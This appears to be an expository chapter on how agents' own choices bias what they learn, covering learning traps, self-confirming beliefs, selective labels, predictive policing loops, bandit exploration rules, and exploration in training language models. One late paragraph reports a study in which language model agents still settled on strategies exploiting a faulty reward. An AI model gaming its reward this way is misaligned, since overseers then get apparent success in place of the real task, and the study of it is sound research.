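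In 2025, however, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reported that a model trained for much longer than usual solved some problems on which the original model had failed in every attempt. The successful-groups formula may explain why this result differs from others, because a short run may only strengthen existing habits, while a longer one gives rare methods enough successes to spread. Nobody has yet tested this by counting the successful groups in models of that size.

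Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, provide more recent figures for two small Qwen models on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | First attempt, before training | First attempt, after | At least one success in eight, before | At least one success in eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.7% | 29.4% | 35.9% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 51.6% |

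The first-attempt figures are averages over eight attempts per problem. With eight attempts, training clearly increased the share of problems each model could solve. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who were concerned with much larger numbers of attempts. In the two-problem example, the original model would have only an 8% chance of solving the harder problem in eight attempts, so the loss of that ability would be hard to detect.

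Even if the trained model solves more problems, its answers become more alike, which can stop further learning. In what researchers call *entropy collapse*, a model puts nearly all its probability on a few ways of continuing a text. Its attempts at a problem then tend to succeed or fail together. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99% of the time. If its chance is 99% or 1%, only 8% of groups contain both, and the model learns nothing from the rest. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the diversity of the 8B model's output fell sharply early in training, and its improvement later slowed considerably.

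Yang and colleagues tried to restore some of the lost diversity before continuing the training. They taught each model to imitate a slightly more random version of itself, which raises the probability of less likely words without changing the words' ranking. For example, if one word had a probability of 1% and its only alternative had 99%, the less likely word would rise to about 2%. After further reinforcement learning, first-attempt success reached 31.5% for the 4B model and 36.6% for the 8B model, and success within eight attempts reached 46.1% and 54.7%. The gains were smaller when they only made the practice attempts more random, without first changing the model.

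## General rules that the agent's own data never contradict

An agent usually generalizes beyond the option it tried. A manager who gets late deliveries from one small supplier may decide that small suppliers are unreliable and order only from large ones. After that, the manager gets no evidence about any small supplier, including those whose punctual deliveries would have shown that the rule was too broad.

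Unlike the hot stove effect, which starts with a misleading result, a rule of this kind can start with accurate results. The supplier may really have been unreliable, and the manager's mistake was to draw the wrong conclusion about the other suppliers.

### Friendly and dangerous bees

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, studied this with a game in which the same choice always had the same result. The 101 participants played beekeepers and met 16 kinds of bee, which differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. The four kinds with one combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes, were dangerous, and the other twelve were friendly. Harvesting honey earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and cost 10 cents if they were dangerous, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. Half the participants had partial feedback and half had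 full feedback.

A participant stung by striped bees with six legs might conclude that all six-legged bees are dangerous. A participant who follows this rule avoids eight kinds of bee, four of them friendly, and is never stung again but misses a third of the available honey.

After 64 hives, the participants made further choices without feedback. Those who had learned from partial feedback were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those with full feedback. Their choices matched a one-feature rule 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the full-feedback group. Someone who followed the true rule perfectly would match the one-feature rule 75% of the time, because the two rules differ on only four of the 16 kinds. The partial-feedback group was therefore making a specific mistake and not just choosing more erratically.

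These participants explored at first, harvesting more of the first 16 hives than the group with full feedback, but they stopped too soon. Harvesting one of the avoided hives at random would have cost 4 cents on average and had an even chance of disproving their one-feature rule. The true rule earns 8 cents more per 16 hives. But a participant who is sure of the one-feature rule expects to lose 10 cents on such a test and learn nothing.

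Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief of this kind a *learning trap*. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 45% of Rich and Gureckis's participants who received partial feedback settled on a one-feature rule, and only about 20% learned the true one. The finding seems solid, since FORRT's online record of replication attempts lists two successful replications and no failures in its entry *The limits of learning*.

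Rich and Gureckis also ran simulations in 2015 to find out what causes the trap. Their model evaluates each bee by its similarity to earlier ones and can learn which features to attend to.

| Bees whose value the model learns | Attention to features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those it approaches | Adjusts with experience | It keeps avoiding some friendly bees |
| All | Adjusts with experience | It soon gets the best possible score |
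| Those it approaches | Stays equal | It learns more slowly but ends close to the best score |
| All | Stays equal | It does poorly, because it avoids too many friendly bees |
| An equally large random sample | Adjusts with experience | It has no lasting bias |

Learning to ignore some features helps when the model gets full feedback, and does harm only when the model's own choices determine what it sees. A shortage of data doesn't cause the trap, because the random sample was no larger than the one the model chose.

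### Getting out of the trap

More practice hardly helps. In one of Budiono and colleagues' experiments, 19 participants who had settled on a one-feature rule played a second round alone, and none found the true rule. In the 2015 simulations, giving each bee distinctive marks or hiding some features at random reduced the trap, but only after far more rounds than people had played. Hayes, Young and colleagues report in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that when Rich and Gureckis tried such changes on people in 2018, they didn't work, and some made it harder to learn any rule.

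Reversing the payoffs worked better. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) made twelve kinds of bee dangerous, each causing a small loss, and four friendly, each giving a larger gain. With partial feedback, the odds of using the true rule instead of a one-feature rule were eight times as high. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra attention people give to losses. A simpler possible explanation is that the one-feature rule is now wrong about hives that participants visit. If only striped six-legged bees are friendly, for example, a participant who harvests from all six-legged bees keeps getting stung.

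People can also correct a false rule by watching someone else. Hayes and colleagues showed participants 32 choices by another player, without the results. Among participants with a one-feature rule, such as avoiding six-legged bees, nearly 40% learned the true rule after watching a player who followed it. About 30% learned it after watching a player with the other one-feature rule, who avoided striped bees instead. That player was also wrong, but harvested from some hives that the participant had been avoiding. Participants who already knew the true rule ignored players who followed a wrong one.

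Budiono and colleagues showed a partner's choices one at a time and found a weaker effect. A third of the participants escaped after watching a partner who used the true rule, but fewer than a tenth did after watching one who used the other one-feature rule. In a later paper, *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) concluded that a major obstacle was working out the partner's rule from the choices.

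Young children may need less help avoiding the trap. Liquin and Gopnik found that four- and five-year-olds explored more than adults in a similar game and were less likely to fall into it.

### Beliefs that fit their own results

In game theory, beliefs that survive in this way can be part of a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs and observes nothing that conflicts with them. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a shop may keep its prices high because it expects a larger rival to answer any cut with a price war. If the rival would ignore a small cut, the shop loses sales because of a belief it never tests.

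The shop could have a correct list of everything its rival might do, as the greedy agents misled by decoys had the real world on their list. Other agents leave the truth off their list. The Berk–Nash equilibrium, which the advertising firm described earlier can settle into, also covers these agents. In *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) require the agent's action to be the best one given its belief, and its belief to be the one that best fits the outcomes of that action, among the beliefs it considers possible. A belief fits well if it gives a high probability to what actually happens, measured by the average logarithm of that probability.

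Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a seller who can charge $2 or $10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in $68 and the high price $20. The seller assumes that demand falls by between 3 and 3.5 units for every extra dollar, when it actually falls by 4, and that between 33 and 40 units would sell at a price of zero, when the true figure is 42.

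After the seller has charged $2 for a long time, the best-fitting demand curve is 40 − 3 × price. It predicts 10 sales at $10, for revenue of $100, so the seller raises the price. After a long time at $10, every curve that fits predicts revenue of at least $53 at $2, so the seller lowers the price again and never settles on one. If the share of periods at $10 converges, it must converge to one in 36, where the best-fitting curve predicts revenue of about $67 at either price. The seller's sales figures contradict this curve, because the seller sells 2 units at $10 rather than the predicted 7, but no curve on the seller's list fits the data better.

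### The overconfident team leader

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies an agent who overrates its own ability and never revises that opinion, but is willing to change its mind about outside conditions. The agent's mistake about itself can make its beliefs about those conditions increasingly wrong.

Take a leader who decides how much freedom to give a team. A good team needs more freedom than a poor one, and average output is

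leader's ability + team's quality − 0.8 × |freedom − team's quality|

The leader's ability is 5, but the leader is certain that it is 6. The team's quality is 10, and at first the leader estimates it correctly and gives the team the right amount of freedom. Output should then average 16, in the leader's view, but it averages 15. The leader concludes that the team must be worse than it seemed and gives it less freedom. This lowers output further, and the leader blames the team again. If the leader stays with each level of freedom long enough to learn its average output, and judges the team by that output, the decline goes like this:

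| Freedom | Average output | Leader's new estimate of the team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 9.4 |
| 9.4 | 14.6 | 9.0 |
| 9.0 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| … | … | … |
| 5 | 11 | 5 |

The decline stops when the leader rates the team at 5, expects an output of 6 + 5 = 11, and gets 11. An error of 1 about the leader's ability has led to an error of 5 about the team and reduced output by 4 units. If company rules had fixed the team's freedom at 10, the leader's estimate of the team would have stopped at 9.4 and output would have stayed at 15. Heidhues and colleagues therefore call this learning self-defeating.

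The leader's records contain no warning, because output matches the forecast. Restoring the original freedom would provide one, because the leader would expect an output of 7 and get 15. But a leader who still believed in an ability of 6 would then rate the team at 9.4, and the decline would start again.

The final error is larger when the wrong amount of freedom does more damage. If 0.8 is replaced with 0.5, the leader's estimate of the team stops at 8, and with 0.9 it falls to 0. Underconfidence is much less harmful. A leader who is certain that their own ability is 4 is pleasantly surprised and gives the team too much freedom, but the resulting loss of output dampens the leader's optimism. The estimate stops at 10.6, and output is still 14.6.

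Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs converge in this way under fairly general conditions. The harm depends on the best action being more sensitive to outside conditions than to the agent's ability. If output depends only on the leader's effort and the combined ability of leader and team, the leader underrates the team by just enough to get the total right, and so chooses the right effort.

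*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) supports the theory with laboratory evidence. Overconfident participants repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the results and became more and more mistaken about their surroundings. The agent may not need a fixed opinion of itself to make this mistake. Kaji and colleagues point out that their advertising firm can settle on the same wrong beliefs without one.

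### Outcomes known only for the accepted

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is a known outcome that a prediction program learns from. If the bank rejects everyone without a steady job, it can't tell from its records whether that rule is too strict.

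Records can also mislead when the bank accepts only some members of a group. Suppose a loan officer interviews 100 applicants without steady jobs and lends to the 20 who seem most reliable. Eighteen of them repay, while only half of the other 80 would have done so. A program given the written files but not the interviews will calculate a repayment rate of 90% for the group, although the rate would be 58% if everyone had received a loan. If the bank then lends to all such applicants, it will soon discover the mistake from the defaults. But if the program underestimated the group's repayment rate and the bank stopped lending to them, there would be no new loans to reveal the mistake, as in the hot stove effect.

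Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer whose price determines which cars the buyer gets. For example, suppose the buyer offers a fixed price for used cars. The values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and each car is worth $3,000 more to the buyer than to its owner. An offer of $3,000 attracts the 30% of owners with the cheapest cars, which are worth $4,500 to the buyer on average. The expected profit per offer is 30% of $1,500, or $450, and no other price gives a higher expected profit.

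The buyer knows how many owners will accept each price, but assumes that the price doesn't affect how good the cars are. If cars are worth $4,500, the best offer appears to be $2,250. That price attracts worse cars, worth $4,125 on average, so an even lower offer then looks best. The buyer ends up offering $2,000 for cars worth $4,000 and making $400 per offer. The buyer expects to make only $300 per offer by going back to $3,000, because they don't expect the higher price to bring in better cars.

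Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested whether people correct for such selection in *Endogenous Sample Selection*, a laboratory study published in 2018. Participants made repeated choices that revealed useful but biased information, and they saw all the data they needed to allow for the bias. Almost none did so optimally, and most followed simple rules of thumb. The buyer's mistake therefore seems realistic.

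### Patrols that follow their own records

Police records depend partly on where the police have looked. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models the consequences with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

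Even when patrols are equally likely to find crime in both neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one neighbourhood will end up with more than 90% of the patrols.

The neighbourhood where crime is more common eventually gets nearly all the patrols, however small the difference, but this can take a long time. Suppose each neighbourhood starts with ten balls, and patrols find crime 10% of the time in the first and 5% of the time in the second. By the time the first has 1,000 balls, the second will typically have about 100, and so get 9% of the patrols. If patrols find crime 9% of the time in the second instead of 5%, it will have around 630 balls and still get 39% of the patrols.

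The police in this model measure crime by the number of crimes they find, without considering how many patrols it took to find them. The average number of crimes found per patrol would not have this fault. Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback, but Ensign and colleagues found that these reports don't remove it as long as patrols also add the crimes they discover.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

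Language models and other *sequence models* learn to predict the next item in a record, which can include what people saw and did. Someone who takes an umbrella has probably seen a forecast of rain, so the action is evidence about the weather. A model that acts by predicting what a person would do next may also treat its own choice to take an umbrella as evidence of rain, although it has seen no forecast. Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed this error in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021) and called it an auto-suggestive delusion.

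Suppose a model is trained on the records of technicians who repaired machines with either fault A or fault B. The technicians knew which fault each machine had and chose the matching tool 90% of the time. The model doesn't know which fault a new machine has, so it assigns each a probability of 50%, and it happens to pick tool A. If it treats this choice as a technician's, its probability for fault A rises to 90%, even though it has learned nothing about the machine.

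The result of the repair may not correct the mistake. Suppose the matching tool works 60% of the time and the other tool works 40% of the time. A failure with tool A should then lower the probability of fault A from 50% to 40%, but the deluded model still puts it at 86%. If the model picks tool A again and fails again, its probability for fault A rises to 97%, when it should have fallen to 31%.

Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the model treats its own actions as interventions, which can change the world but are not evidence of its earlier state. The model should still learn from the results of those actions. Raymond Douglas and colleagues reported in 2024 that further training on a model's own actions can also remove the error, because the training data then includes choices made without the hidden knowledge. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards trains models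 on their own attempts, so it should reduce the error in the kinds of task they practise.

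## Choosing actions so that errors can be found

The manager can discover that dropping supplier B was a mistake only by ordering from B again or finding other evidence of how it performs. Bandit theorists have designed rules that make such repeat trials automatic. The three best-known rules differ in how they choose which option to retry and when.

### Epsilon-greedy: trials at random

The *epsilon-greedy* rule has three steps:

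1. Try each option once.
2. In each later round, choose an option at random with probability ε, and otherwise choose the one with the highest average.
3. Update the average of the chosen option and return to step 2.

With two suppliers and ε at 10%, the manager places a random order with B about once every 20 weeks, however bad its record. New deliveries will therefore eventually correct an undeserved bad average. But the random orders never stop, so if B really is worse by 20 percentage points, they cause an average of one extra late delivery every 100 weeks, and regret grows in proportion to time.

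A smaller ε reduces the loss from random trials but lets errors last longer. Foster and Rakhlin balance these effects for an agent that knows the number of rounds, T, in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, random trials among A options add at most εT to regret, and the remaining errors in the averages add about √(AT/ε). The two amounts are equal when ε is (A/T)^(1/3), which for two options is 13% over 1,000 rounds and 1.3% over a million. Total regret then grows roughly as A^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so regret per round approaches zero as T increases.

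*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of time if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far. But to set the rate, the agent must know a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the second best. A well-tuned version of this rule did best on almost all of the seven test problems, but no single setting worked reasonably well on all of them. The rule also wastes trials when there are many options, because it explores hopeless ones as often as promising ones.

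### UCB1: a bonus for the unfamiliar

UCB1, which comes from the same paper, replaces chance with a bonus for options the agent knows little about. It assumes that outcomes lie between 0 and 1:

1. Try each option once.
2. Give each option a score of average + √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it.
3. Choose the option with the highest score, update its average and return to step 2.

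After 1,000 rounds, the bonus is 1.18 for an option with 10 trials and 0.37 for one with 100. An option that has failed all 10 of its trials therefore scores 1.18 and outranks an option with an average of 0.9 over 890 trials, which scores 1.02.

The bonus of a neglected option keeps growing, because t rises while n stays the same. After one late delivery, B's score is √(2 ln t). Even if every delivery from A arrived on time, the manager would go back to B for the seventh order.

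Regret stays low because each mistake makes the next one less likely. In round t, for a given number of trials, the probability that an option's average falls short of its true value by more than the bonus is at most 1/t⁴, so the best option's score is almost never below its true value. An inferior option can then be chosen only if its bonus is large, and every trial shrinks that bonus. Auer and colleagues proved that over T rounds, the agent chooses an option that is worse by a gap Δ at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times on average, plus a small constant. With a gap of 0.2, that is about 2,800 times in a million rounds. For 1,000 rounds, the formula gives about 1,400, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds.

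With the least favorable gaps, regret grows roughly as √(AT). Foster and Rakhlin show that no rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. In practice, UCB1 explores more than it needs to. A variant that gives smaller bonuses to options whose outcomes vary less did much better in nearly all of the experiments by Auer and colleagues, but they could not prove a bound on its regret.

A smaller bonus that doesn't grow with time, such as √(η/n) with a fixed η, is not safe. Suppose η is 1 and B has been late three times in a row. B's score stays at 0.58 while A's settles near 0.7, so the manager never returns to B unless A has a very bad run. A supplier that is on time 90% of the time has a 0.1% chance of starting this way. With η at 2, the manager would drop such a supplier after five late deliveries in a row, a 1 in 100,000 chance, and with η at 3, after seven, a 1 in 10 million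 chance.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that no fixed η can eliminate this risk. In place of η, UCB1 uses 2 ln t, which has no upper limit.

### Thompson sampling: choosing by the chance of being best

For options that either succeed or fail, Thompson sampling works like this:

1. Describe the belief about each option's success rate as a probability distribution. Before any trials, the agent might treat all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
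2. Draw one rate at random from each option's distribution.
3. Choose the option with the highest draw, update its distribution with the result and return to step 2.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares the rules on an example with three options. The agent has tried the first two 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. A greedy agent would choose the first. Epsilon-greedy would divide its random trials equally among the three, although the second is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability, given the data, that it is the best, which is 82% for the first, 18% for the third and practically zero for the second.

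Suppose the manager is sure that A is on time 70% of the time and had no opinion about B before its late delivery. The manager now gives B a 9% chance of being better than A, so each week the manager orders from B with that probability. The average wait until the next order from B is 11 weeks. It rises to 37 weeks after a second late delivery and about 120 after a third, but the manager always orders from B again eventually.

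Foster and Rakhlin give an upper bound of √(AT log A) on regret averaged over problems drawn from the agent's prior. For a fixed problem, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a bound that grows with the logarithm of time, and notes that the prior strongly affects regret. For example, a manager whose initial belief was as strong as if B had already delivered late 20 times would almost never order from B.

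Drawing from the beliefs is easy in this example but can be slow in complicated models. *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits* (2024) identifies this as an obstacle to large-scale use and notes that standard versions of the method draw for every option in every round, even when the beliefs are already precise.

All three rules prevent permanent neglect of an option, but the hot stove effect still biases the averages at any finite time. When Nie and colleagues simulated a UCB rule, options that it greatly underestimated after 100 rounds tended to be tried less often later.

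### Slow learners and protected trials

Organizations rarely calculate bonuses, but some of their habits have a similar effect. Denrell and March argued that slow, imprecise or forgetful adaptation protects good options. In the earlier model of a safe and a risky option with equal averages, an agent that revised its estimate with a weight of 0.5 chose the risky option 34% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it would choose that option 47% of the time, close to the 50% of an agent with full feedback. But if the risky option suddenly became worse, the slow agent would need 14 trials to make three quarters of the correction, while the fast one would need two.

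Imprecision has a similar drawback. An agent that responds half as strongly to its estimates chooses an option rated −1 about 38% of the time instead of 27%, but chooses one rated +1 only 62% of the time instead of 73%. A forgetful agent tries rejected options again, including those it had good reason to reject.

An organization can also wait longer between decisions. If the manager rejects any supplier whose first delivery is late, a supplier that is on time 90% of the time has a 10% chance of being rejected. If the manager instead places ten orders with each supplier and rejects those with fewer than seven punctual deliveries, the chance falls to 1.3%. When a supplier is on time only 50% of the time, those ten orders bring, on average, two fewer punctual deliveries than ten orders from A would.

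Methods that improve with practice should be guaranteed longer trials, so that they have time to mature before their results are compared. Levitt and March found that competency traps are more likely when an organization chooses quickly between methods and learns each one slowly. In the accounting example, the better program overtook the old one on its 14th use, after a total loss of 33. An office needs spare money and staff time, which organization theorists call *slack*, to absorb such a loss. If the new program never improved, a trial of 14 uses would lose about 110, compared with about 40 for a trial of five.

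The office can shorten the trial by comparing the programs at equal levels of practice. On its fifth use, the new program returns 4.7, while the old one returned 3.3 on its fifth. This comparison fails if one program takes longer to master.

Teams can also preserve alternatives by including people with different views. In simulations published in 1991, March found that an organization ended up with more accurate beliefs if some members were slow to adopt its official views, because it could still learn from their differing opinions. The slow learners stayed misinformed for longer, however. Moderate turnover could also help because newcomers, although they knew less than the people they replaced, differed more from everyone else.

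An agent gives up even less by learning from other people's records, but someone has to produce those records. Banihashem and colleagues describe related research in which people who can see each other's results prefer to let others experiment. A platform can get customers to try neglected products by paying them, or by recommending those products while hiding part of the history of results.

The evidence for these designs comes mostly from simulations. Zollo found in field data that the link between confidence and poor mergers was weaker among companies with varied experience or written manuals, but this can't show that either one caused the difference.

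### Evidence without a trial

An agent can sometimes find out what a rejected option would have produced. A publisher can follow the sales of books it turned down, and the manager can ask a neighbouring firm about B's deliveries. This helps most when there are many options. With full feedback, worst-case regret grows roughly as √(T log A) instead of √(AT). For 1,000 options, that is about a twelfth as much. But the records must be comparable. A rejected book may have sold well only because another publisher advertised it heavily.

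Simulations avoid real losses, but their results depend on what their builders assumed. If the builders estimated B's reliability from its single late delivery, every simulated order from B would be late.

Natural variation between cases can also supply the missing evidence, as with the headlines and visitors described earlier. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) introduces a rule called Greedy-First for agents that don't know whether their cases vary enough. The rule starts greedy and regularly tests whether each option has received varied enough cases for its estimates to improve at the expected rate. If an option has not, the rule switches to a standard exploration method. At that point, a person can instead drop the option.

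Greedy-First may never need to explore. Bastani and colleagues cite tests by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets. The greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of exploring rules on more than 400 of them.

### When a retest pays

Without other evidence, the manager can schedule a retest of B. Suppose again that A is on time 70% of the time, and B either 90% or 50%. The manager places up to five orders with B, stops at the first late delivery, and switches to B only if all five arrive on time. B passes this test 59% of the time if its on-time rate is 90%, and 3% of the time if it is 50%.

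Suppose 50 weeks remain after the test. If B is good, the test itself gains 0.8 punctual deliveries on average, and the chance of switching adds 0.59 × 50 × 0.2 = 5.9, for a total of 6.7. If B is bad, the test costs 0.4 and the risk of switching by mistake costs another 0.3, for a total of 0.7. With p as the probability that B is good, the retest is worthwhile if

p × 6.7 > (1 − p) × 0.7

which means that p must be above 9%. The threshold depends on how long the manager could benefit from the discovery:

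| Weeks left after the test | Gain if B is good | Loss if B is bad | Lowest p that justifies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 23% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 50 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 9% |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 7% |

For a manager who started at 50%, p was 17% after one late delivery and 4% after two. At 17%, a retest is worthwhile with 20 weeks left but not with five, and at 4% it isn't worthwhile in any row of the table.

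### Restoring exploration in language models

Training on outcome rewards can make a language model's attempts so similar that it stops learning from them. The simplest remedy is to reward randomness in the choice of words. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this raised first-attempt success only from 29.4% to 29.9% for a 4B model and from 34.3% to 35.4% for an 8B model. The share of problems that the 8B model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 51.6% to 49.8%. Different words can lead to the same answer, so varying the wording does not necessarily make the model explore more.

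In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Song, Kempe and Munos rewarded models for varying their final answers to mathematics problems. They had found that as a model concentrates on the right answers to problems it has solved, its answers to unsolved problems also become less varied. Their first bonus was √(1/N), where N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to that question. This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test results.

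Their likely explanation is that a bandit agent returns to an option because its outcomes are noisy, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is always wrong. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty once an answer has appeared more than four times. Another version penalizes answers that occur repeatedly within the same group of attempts. At the end of training on the harder of their two main problem sets, average test results were:

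| Training method | Llama 8B, first attempt | Llama 8B, at least one success in 32 | Qwen 7B, first attempt | Qwen 7B, at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Bonus for rare answers | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats in a group | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

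Song and colleagues' method requires tasks with a manageable number of distinct answers that a program can check. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead calculates a bonus from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require counting answers.

For agents that act in many steps, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, varied the plan. In a phone-control task, random actions often meant tapping slightly different spots on the same button. They had the model first write a short strategy, with a high degree of randomness, and then choose its action with less. After a failure, the model sometimes also saw the failed strategy, with an instruction to criticize it and propose another. On tasks that the models had not seen in training, success rates were:

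| Task | Before training | Standard training | Varied strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Controlling a phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Rearranging a simulated home | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through tool calls | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

These results also bear on whether training can teach a model to solve new problems. The original programming model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Training with varied strategies reached a success rate of 73%, so the trained model must have solved some problems that the original never solved in those attempts. The best of the other training methods reached 64%. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Szot and colleagues found that the method barely helped a model with 600 million, which presumably couldn't plan well enough. Writing a strategy before every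 action also makes an agent slower.

Training on tasks doesn't necessarily teach an agent to explore. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore an environment without a task, then measured how much their findings helped a separate model with later tasks. Task training could make agents worse at exploring, and poor exploration could leave that model less successful than no exploration.

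Exploration also can't repair a faulty reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), prompting a model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move made it explore more at first. The model took longer to settle on strategies that exploited the reward, but it still did so, and the other remedies in the study didn't prevent this either.

### Where experiments do harm

UCB1 tries every option at least once, which is unacceptable if one of them is a fatal dose. The guarantees for these rules assume that a bad outcome does limited harm and that the agent can continue afterwards. *Conservative* bandit rules, which Bastani and colleagues describe, explore only while their total results stay within a set margin of what an established policy would have achieved. Suppose the manager wants at least 95% of the punctual deliveries that A alone would have provided. Over 60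 weeks A would provide 42, so the manager can lose about two, which allows three orders from a supplier that might never deliver. A limit on total losses still doesn't prevent a single disaster, so an agent needs simulations or other people's records to learn about dangerous options.

A changing environment creates the opposite problem, because rules designed for a fixed one test options that look worse less and less often. After a million rounds with one supplier that is on time 70% of the time and another that is on time 90% of the time, UCB1 would try the worse one only about once in 20,000 rounds. If that supplier then improved, its long record of mediocre deliveries would delay the discovery even further. A constant ε and a greater weight on recent results work better here, although both are wasteful when nothing changes.

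Another retest can also become worthwhile because B may have changed. Suppose p has fallen to 4%, but each week there is a 1% chance that B gets new managers, who are equally likely to make it good or bad. After 13 weeks, p is back above 9%, which is enough to justify a test with 50 weeks left if we ignore any later changes.

Experiments often burden people who don't benefit from them. Bastani and colleagues point out that it may be unethical to give a patient a treatment other than the one that looks best for them. A bank that lends to doubtful applicants to test its rules will leave some of them with debts they can't repay. A platform that hides reviews to steer customers towards untested products experiments on them without their knowledge.

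Thompson sampling reduces this conflict by quickly abandoning hopeless options, but doesn't remove it. If the three options in the example from Russo and colleagues were treatments, 18% of the next patients would get a treatment that had worked in two of five cases, although another had worked in 600 of 1,000. Later patients might benefit from what the doctors learned, but the regret formula adds up everyone's outcomes without accounting for whether those 18% agreed to the risk.

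## Correcting what is concluded from the record

Exploration requires some sacrifice in every round, and an agent often has to draw its conclusions after the trials are over. It can still reduce some errors by interpreting the results differently. When the manager placed five trial orders with each of ten equally good suppliers, the best record was probably perfect. The average of all fifty orders would have been close to the true 70%, so it would have predicted the winner's future performance much better than the winner's own record.

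### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of comparable options:

corrected estimate = average + s × (estimate − average)

s = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

Suppose true values centre on 0 and both variances are 1, so s is ½. The highest of three estimates then averages 1.20. True values and errors contribute equally to the differences between estimates, so on average half of an estimate's distance from 0 is error. The chosen option's true value therefore averages 0.60, and halving its estimate is exactly the right correction. Halving would also be right for the highest of a thousand estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend this Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse.

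Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first if some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Each of the other nine labels shows the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these labels is 60, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

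The agent can use the labels to estimate how much the true values vary, a method called *empirical Bayes*. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. That makes s about 7%, so shrinkage lowers the label of 60 to 49.4, and the box with 50 coins comes first. The margin is small, and nine boxes give only a rough estimate of the variance, so luck also contributed to the method's success here.

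Shrinkage can do harm if the assumed variance is wrong. The following figures are for an agent that halves the highest of three estimates because it assumes that true values have a variance of 1:

| Actual variance of true values | Highest estimate | After halving | True value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.95 | 1.51 |

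If the options are more alike than the agent assumes, halving removes only part of the error. If they differ more, halving turns an overestimate of about 0.4 into an underestimate of almost 0.6. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is poorly understood. This is a serious problem for an unprecedented project, because there are no comparable options from which to estimate an average or a variance.

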